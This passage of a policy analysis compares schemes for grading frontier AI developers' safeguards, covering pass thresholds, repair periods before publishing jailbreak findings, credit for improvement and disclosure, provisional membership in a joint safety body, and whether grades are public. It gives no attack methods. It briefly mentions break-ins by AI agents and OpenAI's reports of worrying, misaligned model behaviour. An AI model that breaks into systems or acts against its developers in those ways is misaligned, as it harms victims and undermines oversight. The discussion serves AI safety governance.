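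It is difficult to decide where to set the threshold. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, developers and regulators have no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or how they compare. FAR.AI avoids this problem by basing its minimum on existing practice, but if every developer lacks a necessary defence, the minimum won't require it. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposed grades from A to F that depend partly on whether a company's effort matches the stakes. The whole industry could fail that test, which would inform the public but leave no developer eligible for admission.

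A threshold that requires certain defences could exclude developers of open-weight models, however careful they are. Some of the defences that FAR.AI describes, such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs, work only while the developer controls the computers that run the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also points out that developers cannot recall an open-weight model after release. A joint body could instead require them to test each model for dangerous abilities before release and withhold any that fails, which would be demanding but achievable.

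FAR.AI uses both a ranking and a threshold. The Future of Life Institute grades against a fixed scale. Gray Swan's front page gives results for each hazard but no overall rank or pass mark.

### Time to fix faults first

A private period before publication gives a weak developer a reason to cooperate with its rater, and it keeps attackers from learning about a fault before it is fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which withheld some of its attacks. FAR.AI's announcement does not mention giving the four companies advance notice of their results.

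If the rater waits to publish while a developer makes repairs, customers go on using a weak model without knowing it. A company could also neglect its safeguards until a tester arrived, repair them in the private period and end up with the same published result as a company that had been careful all along. A fixed deadline would limit the delay. If the rater then published both results, for example a failure in March and a pass in May, the developer would get credit for the repair but could not hide that it had needed one.

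Of these schemes, only Brundage and colleagues' includes time for repairs before publication. They do not set a standard deadline for it.

### Credit for improvement

If a scheme gives no credit for improvement, a developer far below the required standard may work hard for a year without changing its rating. Slow updates make this worse. The July 2026 index only considered evidence up to 3 June, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, so a company that fixed a fault on 4 June would have to wait for the next edition to get credit.

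But adding improvement to the grade would mislead anyone who needs to know how safe a developer is now. Suppose a rater adds half of any gain since last year to the current score. A developer that rose from 20 to 45 would get 57.5 and appear safer than one that stayed at 55. Developers would also have an incentive to look bad in the first year. Publishing the current score and the change separately avoids the misleading grade and weakens that incentive, since the low first score stays on the record.

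The Future of Life Institute comes closest to rewarding progress. Its July 2026 report lists each company's recent progress beside its recommendations, but separately from the grade. FAR.AI will add new models as they appear, so a developer can improve its position with its next release. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, a certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level when a company changed something important, which would do more to guard against decline than to reward progress.

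### Credit for sharing information

Of these schemes, only the Future of Life Institute's index scores information sharing separately. FAR.AI and Gray Swan test models, so a developer would not improve its results in their tests by warning its rivals about an attack.

Giving developers credit for disclosure is difficult. In September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour in its models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). Publishing them would lower OpenAI's rating if the rater counted incidents, but raise it if the rater counted reports.

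Medicare's leniency towards nursing homes that admit their errors suggests a better rule, but a rater would need an auditor's access to apply it. An AAL-2 auditor would see records of past incidents and could confirm, without publishing the warnings, that the company had warned its peers. This would give raters evidence of cooperation that they now lack, though Brundage and colleagues do not propose using audits this way.

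### Provisional membership

None of the four schemes offers provisional membership, which would let a developer below the admission bar get some help from a joint safety body while it tried to qualify. AAL-1 is in one sense an easy first step, but it leads to a deeper audit, not to membership in a group of developers.

The five-lab example shows that provisional membership can help one low-rated lab while removing another's reason to improve. With public ratings and a bar of 3, lab D improves enough to join and ends at level 4, while lab E stays outside at level 1. Suppose the body offers both labs provisional membership, which gives them its warnings but withholds its other benefits until they meet the bar through their own work. The warnings raise a lab's level by 1. Lab E accepts and ends at level 2. Full membership is worth 3 to lab D and the effort to qualify offsets 2 of that, so D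 gains 1 by qualifying. D still does the work to qualify if provisional membership is worth less than 1 to it. If it is worth more, D takes the warnings, makes no effort and ends at level 3 instead of 4.

Provisional membership has to be useful to a low-rated developer without making it comfortable to stay provisional. A time limit would help, but a developer that missed the deadline would lose the warnings and become more dangerous again. A body might therefore let provisional status expire for everything except urgent warnings. Existing members would also worry about leaks, so they could begin by sharing information that would do little harm if leaked.

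### Who should see the grades

Keeping grades private may encourage a weak firm to talk more openly, because its customers and critics can't hear what it says. Nuclear operators have cooperated for decades under grades that the public never sees. Keeping technical details secret also protects the public, since a full account of how to break a model would help criminals. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the complete audit report to the company's board, and sometimes to regulators, and publishing only a summary that the auditor confirms is fair.

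However, private grades would deprive people outside the industry of information they already struggle to get. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says the public learned of the recent break-ins by AI agents only from independent researchers and from disclosures by AI firms, victims and government testers. Californian officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but European rules do not require an independent investigation. Governments can be secretive too. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that the White House announced a framework for evaluating the abilities of frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it. Legislators who cannot see a developer's grade, or the test behind it, can hardly judge whether voluntary schemes are working.

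Publishing grades while keeping the details private would address most of the security objection, but low-rated developers would still fear embarrassment. That fear is a better reason to keep grades private if someone with power over the developer still sees them, as the insurer does in nuclear power. If the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI kept its grades private and had no government oversight, a developer with an F would be accountable only to its competitors.
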